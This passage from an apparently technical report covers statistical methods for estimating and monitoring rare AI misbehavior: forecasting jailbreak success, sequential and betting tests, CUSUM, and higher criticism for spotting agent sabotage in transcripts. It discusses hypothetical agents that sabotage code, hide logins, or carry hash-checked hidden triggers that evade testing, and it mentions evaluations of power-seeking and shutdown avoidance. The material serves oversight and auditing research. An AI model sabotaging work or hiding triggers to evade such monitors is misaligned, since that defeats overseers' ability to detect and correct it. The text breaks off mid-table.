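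### Reaching a rare event in stages

Importance sampling and blending require access to a model's weights or token probabilities, which outside evaluators often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and responses. It breaks a rare event into a series of more likely ones and multiplies their probabilities.

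In one test, they estimated how often random prompts would make Claude Sonnet 4.6 write at least 20,000 tokens. They started with 1,000 prompts and kept the 10% with the longest responses, all at least 878 tokens. They then made small random changes to the numbers that generated those prompts, rejecting any change that brought the response below 878 tokens, until they had 1,000 prompts again. The longest 10% of these responses had at least 1,719 tokens, and after another round the cutoff was 8,118. In the final set, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is

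0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 runs, in which plain sampling would be expected to find only one such response. Estimates for open models agreed with plain sampling in the four cases the researchers checked, and they make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

The method needs a measure of how close a response came to the event. Length works for events defined by response length, but sabotage often has no such measure. For example, if a model considers hiding a login but writes a log script that reports every one, the script isn't measurably closer to sabotage than if the model had never considered it.

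### Forecasting from the worst queries

A developer may also want to predict how a model will behave when users send far more queries than any test contains. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts by measuring each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the behavior. A query that produces only harmless responses in a small test can still have an elicitation probability of one in 1,000. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the paper forecasts how the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows.

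They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score will often fall in a straight line at the high end. If ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then

ln(1/n) = aψ(n) + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Converting back to probabilities, the value that one query in n exceeds is

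Q(n) = exp(−C × n^(1/a)), where C = exp(b/a)

Because a is negative, the logarithm of Q(n) shrinks towards zero by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above one in a million and the top 0.1% above one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm has shrunk from −6 to −4, which is two-thirds of its earlier value, and the forecast multiplies it by two-thirds again for each further tenfold increase in n.

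| Number of queries | Logarithm | Expected highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 million (forecast) | −1.19 | 6.5% |

Small changes in the test results can greatly affect the forecast. If the top 0.1% of queries had values above one in 30,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 1.7% to 0.3%.

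Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by many orders of magnitude. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the highest scores.

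Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which is quick to calculate but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 Claude 3.5 Haiku responses to each query and checked them for a keyword. The average error in that test was about 17 percentage points.

They also tested whether different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The model chose between two answers to each question, and forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. In the cases that matter most, where no tested prompt had raised that probability above 50%, the average error was 14 points. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it would do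 as an agent.

Importance sampling could estimate elicitation probabilities for full responses with less compute. Angell and colleagues tried this with 7,725 reworded StrongREJECT requests, using 30% of them to predict the worst cases among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but they covered only about twice as many requests as the sample they were based on, while Jones and colleagues forecast for up to three orders of magnitude more queries than they tested.

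### Forecasting repeated attempts

An attacker can also send the same harmful request many times. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast how many requests will succeed at least once in N attempts. They assume that the chance of success per attempt varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If S(n) is the share of requests that succeed within n attempts, then for large n and N

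S(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − S(n)] × (n/N)^α

Here α describes how many requests have a very low chance of success. The researchers estimate it from the number of successes for each request. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 80% should succeed within 1,000.

Across 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge, forecasts of the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method was off by 12.04 points, mainly because it assumes that any request that fails 100 times will always fail. Forecasts also help in comparing attacks, because the ranking can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters worked less often than a trained attack on the first attempt but more often within 15 attempts.

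These were not rare failures, since at least 72% of requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts in every combination. The formula also implies that every request will succeed with enough attempts. If a model would never comply with some requests, forecasts for far more attempts than were tested would be too high.

### Where the assumptions can fail

All of these methods require the developer to define the misbehavior and recognize it when it occurs. A judge's false alarms inflate an importance sampling estimate just as they inflate a raw flag rate. People therefore still need to check the flagged transcripts, starting with the ones with the largest weights.

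Importance sampling and blending also depend on the altered version misbehaving in the same ways as the original. This is plausible for harmful requests, where the altered version refuses less, but less so for sabotage, which is not just a failure to refuse. A model trained to sabotage might write crude bugs, while the original, if it sabotages at all, might write subtle ones. A developer could build two altered versions by different methods and compare the estimates. A large disagreement would reveal a problem, but agreement wouldn't rule one out, because both versions could fail to produce a kind of sabotage that the original commits.

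Forecasts are accurate only if the trend among the worst test queries continues beyond the test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion extends a line fitted to ten points by six orders of magnitude, twice as many as Jones and colleagues tested. A small group of unusual queries could break the trend without appearing in the test.

The test queries must also resemble those in deployment, because small differences can greatly change the results. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each StrongREJECT request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of responding harmfully to a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance with one of the rewordings. Eshra and colleagues found that changing how they generated random prompts could change a model's estimated rate of extremely long responses from 0.9%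 to 55%. They warn against treating their estimates as deployment rates.

Realistic test queries reduce this problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimated misbehavior rates by running new models in simulated deployment conversations. Their estimates predicted rates after release better than tests on deliberately difficult conversations did. The approach also worked with public chat data, so outside researchers could use it. But it still relies on counting cases, so it can't measure very low rates unless combined with the other methods.

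A model that acts on a hidden trigger would break several of these assumptions at once. Suppose one task in a million involves code that mentions a certain company, and an agent always sabotages that code but never sabotages anything else. Importance sampling on 1,000 tasks that don't mention the company would correctly estimate a sabotage rate of zero for those tasks. An altered version of the agent might sabotage them, but those sabotage transcripts would have zero weight because the original would never write them. A forecast would also fail, because the elicitation probability jumps from 0 to 100% with no earlier trend. The only requirement that might be no harder to meet than usual is defining and recognising sabotage.

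Wu and Hilton suggest testing a model on a distribution broad enough to include any input it might receive in deployment, even if each input has only a tiny probability. Importance sampling would still have to find an input that triggers the misbehavior, and a model could make that practically impossible by checking its input against a cryptographic hash, a code that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Methods that extrapolate from a model's internal activity don't need to find such an input, so Wu and Hilton want to develop these methods further, even though they were less accurate in the experiments.

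## Testing continuously as transcripts arrive

A deployed agent produces new transcripts every day, and a manager will want to check the results before reaching the planned sample size. Stopping early can save a lot of reading, but it requires a test designed for it.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Suppose the manager will accept a sabotage rate of 0.1%, and the agent's true rate is exactly that. The manager reads transcripts in batches of 100 and calculates an ordinary p-value after each batch. This is the probability of finding at least this many cases if the rate is 0.1%. The manager raises the alarm if the p-value is below 5%.

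| Transcripts read | Cases that trigger an alarm | False-alarm chance of a single check | False-alarm chance when checking every batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 800 | 3 | 4.7% | 6.8% |
| 1,300 | 4 | 4.3% | 8.5% |
| 1,900 | 5 | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| 3,200 | 7 | 4.5% | 12.4% |

Each check on its own keeps the risk of a false accusation below 5%, but the agent has to pass all of them. If two of its first 300 transcripts happen to contain sabotage, the manager accuses it, even if the next 3,000 would have been clean.

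The risk grows faster when the events are common, as with a monitor's raw flags. A two-sided test with a 5% significance level gives a false alarm 19% of the time over ten equally spaced checks, and 32% over fifty. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a manager who never stops checking is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured the problem on two datasets with a rolling test it describes as the industry default. The test raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in the other.

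### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which updates the likelihood ratio after every observation and stops when the ratio is high or low enough. Suppose the manager wants to distinguish a sabotage rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, with a 5% risk of each kind of error. A bad transcript is ten times as probable at the higher rate, so it adds ln 10, or 2.303, to the log-likelihood ratio. A clean transcript adds ln(0.99/0.999), or −0.00905.

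The stopping thresholds follow from the error rates. Suppose the manager raises the alarm when the likelihood ratio reaches A. Every sequence of transcripts that ends in an alarm is then at least A times as probable at the 1% rate as at the 0.1% rate. The same must be true of the total probability of an alarm, so

A ≤ (probability of an alarm at 1%) / (probability of an alarm at 0.1%)

Wald treated the two sides as equal, which gives A = 0.95/0.05 = 19. The same reasoning gives a threshold of 1/19 for clearing the agent. On the log scale, the likelihood ratio starts at 0, and the manager raises the alarm at +2.94 and clears the agent at −2.94.

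The manager clears the agent if the first 326 transcripts are all clean, and raises the alarm if two of the first 185 are bad. One bad transcript offsets the evidence from about 254 clean ones, so an agent with exactly one bad transcript needs 580 clean ones before the manager clears it.

Wald's estimate of the average test length is the average final log-likelihood ratio divided by each transcript's average contribution, which is the KL divergence. At a 1% rate, the test should end at +2.94 in 95% of runs and at −2.94 in the other 5%, for an average of 2.65. Each transcript contributes 0.0141 on average, so the test should take about 190 transcripts. At a 0.1% rate, the average contribution is −0.0067, and the test should take about 390.

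These estimates ignore overshoot. Because one bad transcript adds 2.3, the total usually jumps well past the alarm threshold. The estimate of 190 is too low, since an alarm requires at least two bad transcripts and an agent with a 1% rate takes 200 transcripts on average to produce them. Adding up the probabilities of all possible sequences gives more accurate averages. The table compares them with the fixed test from earlier, which allows two failures in 628 transcripts.

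| Average number of transcripts | Agent with a 0.1% rate | Agent with a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wald's test, approximate | 390 | 190 |
| Wald's test, exact | 415 | 247 |
| Fixed test, read to the end | 628 | 628 |
| Fixed test, stopped at the third failure | 624 | 293 |

Wald's test has exact error rates of 2.3% for false alarms and 5.1% for misses, close to the fixed test's 2.6% and 5.0%. The last row shows that much of the saving on bad agents doesn't require a sequential test. Once a third failure appears, the fixed test's verdict can't change, so the manager can stop reading. Wald's test saves more on good agents, because it can clear them early.

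Wald's test has no maximum length. Testing an agent with a rate of about 0.4%, between the two hypotheses, takes about 530 transcripts on average, and some tests continue well past 628. The manager clears such an agent a little over half the time. A manager who wants an alarm at 0.4% needs an alternative hypothesis lower than 1%, which makes the test longer.

The calculation also assumes that people or a perfect monitor confirm each case. Suppose the manager uses only the raw flags of a monitor that catches 80% of sabotage and flags 5% of innocent transcripts. The flag rate is then 5.075% for the better agent and 5.75% for the worse one. Wald's test takes about 6,000 transcripts on average for either agent, which is about half the 12,000 that a fixed test would need but far more than Wald's test takes when reviewers check the flags. Using raw flags also requires the manager to know the false-positive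 rate almost exactly.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

With Wald's test, the manager must choose two specific rates and stop at one of two thresholds. An e-process is more flexible. One can think of it as the wealth of someone who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets against the null hypothesis, at odds that would be fair if the null were true.

If the null is a sabotage rate of at most 0.1%, one possible bet multiplies the manager's wealth by 10 after a bad transcript and by 0.991 after a clean one. At a rate of exactly 0.1%, the average multiplier is

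0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.991 = 1

so the manager doesn't gain on average. At lower rates, the manager loses. These multipliers are the likelihood ratios from Wald's test, and the manager's wealth is their running product.

*CELEUS* (2026), a method for certifying a language model's average risk from selected test samples, uses a general definition. An e-process is a quantity that starts at 1, is never negative, and has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, whatever rule someone uses to decide when to stop. Ville's inequality, published by the mathematician Jean Ville in 1939, then limits the chance that it ever becomes large:

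P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For a 5% significance level, the manager raises the alarm when the wealth reaches $20. To see why this works, suppose the manager stops betting at that point. If an innocent agent had more than a 5% chance of producing $20, those runs alone would bring the average final wealth above $1, which is impossible with fair bets.

The total risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5% however long the test runs, even if the manager checks the result after every transcript, pauses, or extends the test because the result was close. The manager can also change the size of the bet or choose different tasks, provided they make each decision before seeing the transcript it affects and the null hypothesis covers the new tasks.

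This freedom reduces power somewhat. Suppose the agent's rate is 1%. The fixed test detects it within 628 transcripts 95% of the time, while the betting test reaches $20 in that time 91% of the time. The risk of a false alarm by then is similar, at 2.6% for the fixed test and 2.1% for the betting test. But a manager who has not yet reached $20 can continue, and will eventually raise the alarm on an agent with a 1% rate. At that rate, the betting test raises the alarm after about 280 transcripts on average.

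The manager's bets grow fastest when they match the agent's true rate. A manager who doesn't know what rate to expect can split the initial dollar between several bets, such as 50 cents on a rate of 1% and 50 cents on 10%. If the true rate is 1%, the bet on 1% has to grow to $20 from 50 cents instead of from $1. That requires an extra ln 2, or 0.69, of evidence, which takes about 49 more transcripts. The manager can also estimate the rate from earlier transcripts and update the bet as the estimate changes.

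Ville's inequality applies only if each bet is fair, meaning that the chance of sabotage in the next transcript is at most 0.1% given everything that came before. Related transcripts can violate this condition. Suppose the same unusual prompt causes sabotage in two transcripts. The manager's wealth grows a hundredfold, enough for an alarm, although the two cases are close to a single piece of evidence. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore suggests monitoring how each observation is distributed given the earlier ones, instead of treating observations as independent. A simpler solution is to count each group of related transcripts as one observation.

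### When the behavior changes partway

An agent may behave well for months and then start misbehaving more often, perhaps after an update. A running total of the evidence is slow to show this change because it still includes the evidence from the good months. After 10,000 transcripts at a 0.1% misbehavior rate, the log-likelihood ratio averages about −67. If the rate then rises to 1%, each transcript adds 0.0141 on average, and the total takes about 5,000 more transcripts to reach +2.94.

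CUSUM, or cumulative sum, a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, fixes this by never letting the total fall below zero. If ℓ is the log-likelihood ratio of the latest transcript, the new total is

S = max(0, previous S + ℓ)

The manager raises the alarm when S reaches a threshold. S stays at or near zero during long periods of good behavior, so evidence starts building up as soon as the behavior changes.

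Because CUSUM runs indefinitely, it will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. The manager therefore chooses how often to accept one. The table shows the trade-off for a change from 0.1% to 1%, with S at zero when the change happens.

| Alarm threshold for S | Average transcripts between false alarms | Average transcripts to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| ln 20 | 7,100 | 220 |
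| ln 200 | 62,000 | 370 |
| ln 2,000 | 620,000 | 530 |

At the higher thresholds, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 160 transcripts to the delay. For an agent that runs 1,000 episodes a day, moving from the lowest threshold to the highest reduces false alarms from one a week to one every 20 months and raises the average delay from about five hours to thirteen.

These numbers depend on the manager knowing both rates. *Who Drifted* compared an e-process with Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, in tests for changes in an AI judge's standards. Page–Hinkley needed extra data for calibration, while the e-process needed none. Page–Hinkley raised false alarms on 8% and 3% of streams in the two datasets, but detected a subtle shift towards lenient grading only 8% and 40% of the time. On a larger artificial shift, its average delay was 295, compared with 120 for the e-process. The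 e-process detected all the shifts, provided it had enough reference items to grade.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

A developer who updates a model may want to know whether its behavior has changed at all. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a betting test that needs only the models' outputs. The old and new versions answer the same prompts, and a classifier scores each answer for some behavior, such as toxicity. A small neural network, trained on earlier batches, then bets that the two versions' scores will differ in the next batch. The auditor raises the alarm when the wealth from these bets reaches $20.

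The researchers removed the safety training from three open models, saving ten versions of each as they did so. Even for the versions closest to the original, the test detected the change in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 prompts, and larger changes took fewer prompts to detect. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. The mathematical guarantee is a stronger reason to trust that limit than this measurement, which used only 24 runs per model.

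Developers often expect small changes and don't want an alarm for each one. The researchers therefore added a tolerance, which reduces the winnings from every bet so that the test responds only to larger differences. In one example, they set the tolerance to match how much Llama 3's translations change when the prompt includes a few worked examples. They then replaced Llama 3 with Aya 23, a better translator, and the test detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts.

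These changes affected many of the answers. Richter and colleagues warn that their test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which may never appear in ordinary prompts. They also note that designing a score for deception or sandbagging is an open problem, and the test can't be used to detect either without one.

### Raising the alarm before an episode ends

Sequential tests can also run inside a single episode. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, used one to decide when to stop an agent that was likely to give a wrong answer. After every step, another model, called a verifier, scores the work so far. The null hypothesis is that the agent will succeed, and the test statistic is the likelihood ratio of all the scores up to that point:

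probability of these scores if the agent fails / probability of these scores if it succeeds

If these probabilities were known, the ratio would be an e-process, and raising an alarm when it reached 1/α would keep the probability of a false alarm at or below α. But the researchers estimate the ratio from labelled transcripts, so this guarantee no longer holds. To correct for this, they run the test on a separate set of successful transcripts and record the highest ratio each one reaches. They then set the alarm threshold high enough that, with high confidence, few successful transcripts will ever cross it.

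The researchers allowed false alarms on up to 40% of successful transcripts for questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents.

| Method | Failing transcripts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw scores | 84% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 84% | 41% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Verifier's scores with a calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |

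The second method used a randomised version of Ville's inequality, which allows a few extra alarms at the last step. On mathematics problems, E-valuator halted failing attempts after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods, with a 30% limit on false alarms.

False-alarm limits of 30% or 40% may make sense when a false alarm only wastes a little computing. An overseer accusing an agent of sabotage needs a far lower limit, which requires many more calibration transcripts. The zero-failure formula gives the minimum number when the false-alarm limit α replaces the misbehavior rate and δ, the accepted risk that the chosen threshold breaks this limit, replaces 5%. If the total risk is divided between α and δ as the researchers divided it, a 5% limit requires at least 116 successful transcripts. A limit of 0.008%, low enough that a flag could offset a prior of one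 in 10,000, requires about 163,000.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested whether using the likelihood ratio improves on a simpler monitor. Their simpler monitor raises an alarm when the verifier's latest score crosses a fixed threshold, which they choose from labelled transcripts to limit false alarms. On mathematics problems, it had similar power to E-valuator with a calibrated threshold and raised alarms earlier, after about half of a transcript. The version of E-valuator that relied on Ville's inequality exceeded its false-alarm limit on one of the two models when the limit was 5% or 10%.

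This conflicts with the HotpotQA results, where a calibrated threshold on the raw scores caught less than half as many failures as E-valuator. The two studies used different verifiers for these tests, and a likelihood ratio helps most when the pattern of scores over time contains information that no single score does. Schirmer and colleagues also measured delay only on the transcripts each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches only obvious failures can look faster than one that also catches difficult ones.

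The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of test. The monitors caught nearly all harmful responses in one dataset when they used a classifier trained to spot harmful text as a model writes it, but less than 80% of harmful conversations in another when they used a general safety classifier. Schirmer and colleagues also tried replacing the mathematics verifier with the model's own confidence in each word, which requires almost no extra computation. Power then fell from over 90% to about 50% at a 30% false-alarm limit.

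### Choosing the next test from the last result

Auditors rarely test at random. If an agent behaves suspiciously on one kind of task, they try more tasks like it. This makes an ordinary p-value invalid, because the choice of tasks depends on earlier results. Zhou and colleagues use e-processes to account for this dependence.

They test the hypothesis that a system has no failure mode. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least 5% of use and on which the system's accuracy is below a chosen level. Before each test, the auditor picks a group and bets that the system will do badly on it. If there is no failure mode, the system meets the chosen accuracy on every group, so no strategy for picking groups can make money on average.

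In a simulation with 448 science questions, the researchers gave an AI system poor accuracy on chemistry and let the auditor check up to 250 answers. An auditor who knew where the problem was could prove it existed with as few as 15 to 25 answers. An auditor who had to learn where it was from the results needed more, but still did much better than one following a fixed plan. The best method in this setting split the auditor's money between bets starting at different times, so that early, badly aimed guesses would not use it all up.

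Passing an audit is harder to interpret. The researchers also test the auditor's claim that their strategy will find a failure mode within a set number of observations. They prove that no test valid at every stopping time can reject this claim with more power than its significance level before that number is reached. Until then, the test can't distinguish an auditor who is about to find a problem from one who never will. Even afterward, a system can pass because the auditor looked in the wrong places. In the simulations, systems with a real failure mode often passed fixed-plan audits.

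Adaptive testing is useful to an overseer looking for sabotage mainly because it can find tasks on which sabotage is more common. If an agent sabotages one episode in 10,000 overall but one in 20 when the task involves access logs, an auditor who suspects this can collect strong evidence from a few dozen such episodes. The result would show that the agent sabotages these tasks, but it would not measure the agent's overall misbehavior rate.

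### Watching many streams at once

A developer may monitor the same agent on hundreds of kinds of tasks, with a separate betting test for each. If the developer raises the alarm whenever any test reaches $20, the risk of a false alarm adds up across the tests. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares four ways to combine the tests. Its main simulation used 250 streams and a 1% significance level, so the test on a single stream would need to reach $100.

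| Rule | Alarm condition | A few streams affected | 75% of streams affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | One stream reaches $25,000 | Fast | Slower |
| Average | The mean wealth reaches $100 | Fast | Slower |
| Product | All the wealth multiplied together reaches $100 | No alarm after 1,000 steps | Within about 50 steps |
| Balanced | The mean of the average and the product reaches $100 | Fast | Within about 50 steps |

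The product rule does badly when few streams are affected because the bets on the others tend to lose money, and multiplying by those losses wipes out the gains. When about 30% of the streams were affected, all four rules took a similar time. The balanced rule adds little delay in any of these cases, so it is a sensible default for a developer who doesn't know how widespread a problem would be. The product rule also requires the streams to be independent, while the average remains valid if they are not.

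Each step in the simulation adds one observation to every stream, so 50 steps represent 12,500 observations. When only one stream is affected, watching many streams increases the number of transcripts needed to detect it. In the sabotage example, going from one stream to 250 under the Bonferroni rule requires an extra ln 250, or 5.5, of evidence from the affected stream, which takes about 390 more transcripts at a 1% sabotage rate. Tests that follow a group of agents over many turns have the same problems of repeated checking, and Rose and colleagues note that extending their collusion detectors to many turns would call for sequential methods.

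### Waiting for the first case

None of these methods can warn of rare, conspicuous sabotage before it happens. Each clean transcript lowers the likelihood ratio and the bettor's wealth, and either lowers the CUSUM total or leaves it at zero. At a misbehavior rate of p, the first case still takes an average of 1/p episodes to appear.

As the rates fall, the number of transcripts Wald's test needs therefore grows in the same proportion as for a fixed test. To distinguish a misbehavior rate of one in 100,000 from one in 10,000, Wald's test needs about 42,000 transcripts on average if the agent has the lower rate and 25,000 if it has the higher one, compared with 63,000 for a fixed test. It needs at least 33,000 transcripts to clear an agent, even if none contains misbehavior.

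## Pooling weak evidence across many episodes

A manager can combine weak evidence from many transcripts instead of waiting for one conclusive case. The easiest case is an agent that sabotages every episode. With the research-sabotage auditors' flag rates of 51% and 31%, each episode adds an average of 0.086 to the log-likelihood ratio. Raising the probability of sabotage from 1% to 99% takes a likelihood ratio of 99 × 99, or 9,801, which has a natural log of 9.19. Dividing 9.19 by 0.086 gives about 107 independent episodes.

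Because 107 is based on an average, a sample of that size would fall short about half the time. The manager would need about 230 episodes to have a 95% chance of reaching 99%. At 90 minutes per audit, even 107 episodes would take 160 hours.

### Averaging the scores

An agent that sabotages only some of its episodes is much harder to catch. Suppose a share ε of N transcripts is bad, and the monitor's suspicion scores are scaled so that innocent transcripts average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while bad transcripts average d with the same standard deviation. A d of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, slightly better than the best AI auditors achieved on sabotaged research.

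The manager could average all the scores and raise the alarm if the result is too high. If every transcript is innocent, the average has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√N. If a share ε is bad, the mean rises to εd and the standard deviation hardly changes. A 5% significance level puts the alarm threshold at 1.645/√N, and 80% power requires the mean to be another 0.842/√N above that. The manager therefore needs

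εd ≥ 2.487/√N, which means N ≥ 6.2/(εd)²

With d = 1, detecting a 1% misbehavior rate takes about 62,000 transcripts, and detecting a 0.1% rate takes 6.2 million. A behavior that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many transcripts to detect. The human auditors' AUROC of 0.59 corresponds to a d of only 0.32, at which detecting a 1% rate would take about 600,000 transcripts. The manager must also know the average score of innocent transcripts very precisely, since even with d = 1, a 0.1% rate moves the average by only a thousandth of a standard deviation.

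By the same inequality, detection requires εN bad acts, or about 2.5√N/d. With d = 1, that is 250 acts in 10,000 episodes, 2,500 in a million and 25,000 in 100 million. A busier agent can therefore commit more sabotage in total before averaging detects it, but only in a smaller share of its episodes.

### Counting extreme scores

Averaging works badly when bad transcripts stand out, because it mixes each one with many innocent ones. With d = 4 and ε = 1%, averaging needs about 3,900 transcripts. The manager could instead count only scores above a threshold that about 61% of bad transcripts reach, but just one innocent transcript in 10,000 does.

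Dividing the rule-of-three number by that true-positive rate gives 2.996/(0.01 × 0.61), or about 500 transcripts, for a 95% chance of catching at least one case of misbehavior. If none of the 500 transcripts contains misbehavior, the chance of any false flag is just under 5%, so the manager can raise the alarm on a single flag.

A strict threshold is a poor choice when the signal is faint, because few bad transcripts reach it. The table shows roughly how many transcripts each method needs to detect a 1% misbehavior rate with 80% power at a 5% significance level.

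| Shift d | AUROC | Average of all scores | Flags at 1% false positives | Flags at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 62,000 | 94,000 | 700,000 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 15,500 | 5,500 | 8,100 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 6,900 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 3,900 | 990 | 260 |

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, studied the same problem in a commercial setting. Companies that resell access to AI models can secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. Zhang et al. detect these substitutions by requesting random numbers or strings, which different models produce with different biases, and using a classifier to score how much each response differs from the advertised model's output.

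They tested this by mixing real responses from 17 commercial models. When the cheaper model supplied 40%, 20%, 10% or 5% of the responses, detection took about 8, 16, 32 or 64 queries. Each halving of the share doubled the number of queries, as the rule of three predicts, whereas with averaging the number would have quadrupled.

The doubling rule holds only if honest responses almost never cross the threshold. For 54 of the 272 pairs of models, many of them close relatives, Zhang and colleagues couldn't separate the responses well enough to expect reliable detection. On the other 218 pairs, a more cautious version of the test used 80 queries to detect a 30% share, with 85% power on average and a 1.7% false-positive rate. That version needs four times as many queries each time the share halves.

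When the signal is faint, even the best test needs four times as many transcripts if the share of bad ones halves. At the usual 5% level and 80% power, it needs about 6.2/(ε²χ²) transcripts, where ε is the share of bad transcripts and χ² measures how much the good and bad score distributions differ. For two bell curves of equal width with means d standard deviations apart, χ² is e^(d²) − 1. With d = 1 and ε = 1%, the best test needs about 36,000 transcripts, compared with 62,000 for averaging the scores.

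### Higher criticism

The best threshold depends on d, and the manager is unlikely to know d for a kind of sabotage nobody has caught. Trying every threshold and reporting the most alarming result would cause too many false alarms. Higher criticism also tries every threshold, but it requires stronger evidence to raise an alarm because it tries so many.

The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea to students in 1976 with a story about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone should have produced 12.5. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, turned this into a method that checks many significance levels at once. Applied to transcripts, it has four steps:

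1. Convert each suspicion score into a p-value, the share of innocent transcripts that score at least as high.
2. For each threshold t, find F(t), the share of transcripts with a p-value of t or less. If every transcript is innocent, this should be about t.
3. Express the excess in standard deviations: √N × [F(t) − t] / √[t(1 − t)].
4. Take the largest value over all thresholds, and raise the alarm if it is higher than innocent transcripts would produce 5% of the time.

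In one simulation, Donoho and Jin drew a million scores and replaced 1,000 of them with scores from a bell curve shifted by 2.04. The table shows the results that mixture should produce on average.

| Threshold t | Flags if all are innocent | Extra flags from 1,000 bad ones | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 604 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 377 | 3.8 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 146 | 4.6 |
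| 0.01% | 100 | 47 | 4.7 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 13 | 4.1 |

Averaging the million scores would give an excess of only 2.0 standard deviations and would detect this mixture about 65% of the time. Higher criticism would detect it more than 80% of the time, although by Donoho and Jin's approximation it needs an excess of about 3.5 to reach significance at the 5% level.

The best threshold here is a score of around 3.4, although a typical bad transcript scores only 2.04. Few bad transcripts score that high, but as the threshold rises, the share of innocent transcripts above it falls even faster than the share of bad ones. Donoho and Jin show that for faint signals in very large samples, the most informative threshold is twice the typical bad score.

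They also recommend ignoring p-values below 1/N. Otherwise, even when no transcript contains misbehavior, there is about a 1% chance that a single extreme score will push the statistic above 10.

*Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) showed that higher criticism also works well for many distributions other than bell curves. The Berk–Jones test, which measures the excess differently, has the same theoretical limits, but *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) reports that it seems to perform better in samples of realistic size. According to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021), it is unclear whether higher criticism can be adapted, without losing power, to monitors that give each transcript several scores, such as one for the code and one for the reasoning.

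Two of the collusion detectors that Rose and colleagues built are closely related to these tests.

### Detecting sabotage without identifying it

In the simulated mixture, the manager could be confident that some transcripts are bad without knowing which. A transcript with a score of x has a likelihood ratio of exp(dx − d²/2). For a typical bad transcript, x equals d, so the ratio is exp(d²/2), or about 8 when d is 2.04. With prior odds of 1 to 999, a transcript with this score has only a 0.8% chance of being bad.

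A typical bad transcript is more likely bad than innocent only if the shift d is at least about √(2 ln(1/ε)), which is 3.7 at a misbehavior rate ε of 0.1%. A much smaller shift is enough to detect that some transcripts are bad. The table gives the approximate d required for each of the three detection methods to reach 80% power at a 5% significance level with a million transcripts.

| Bad transcripts in a million | Detect by averaging | Detect by highest score | Detect by higher criticism | Identify a typical bad transcript |
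|---|---|---|---|---|
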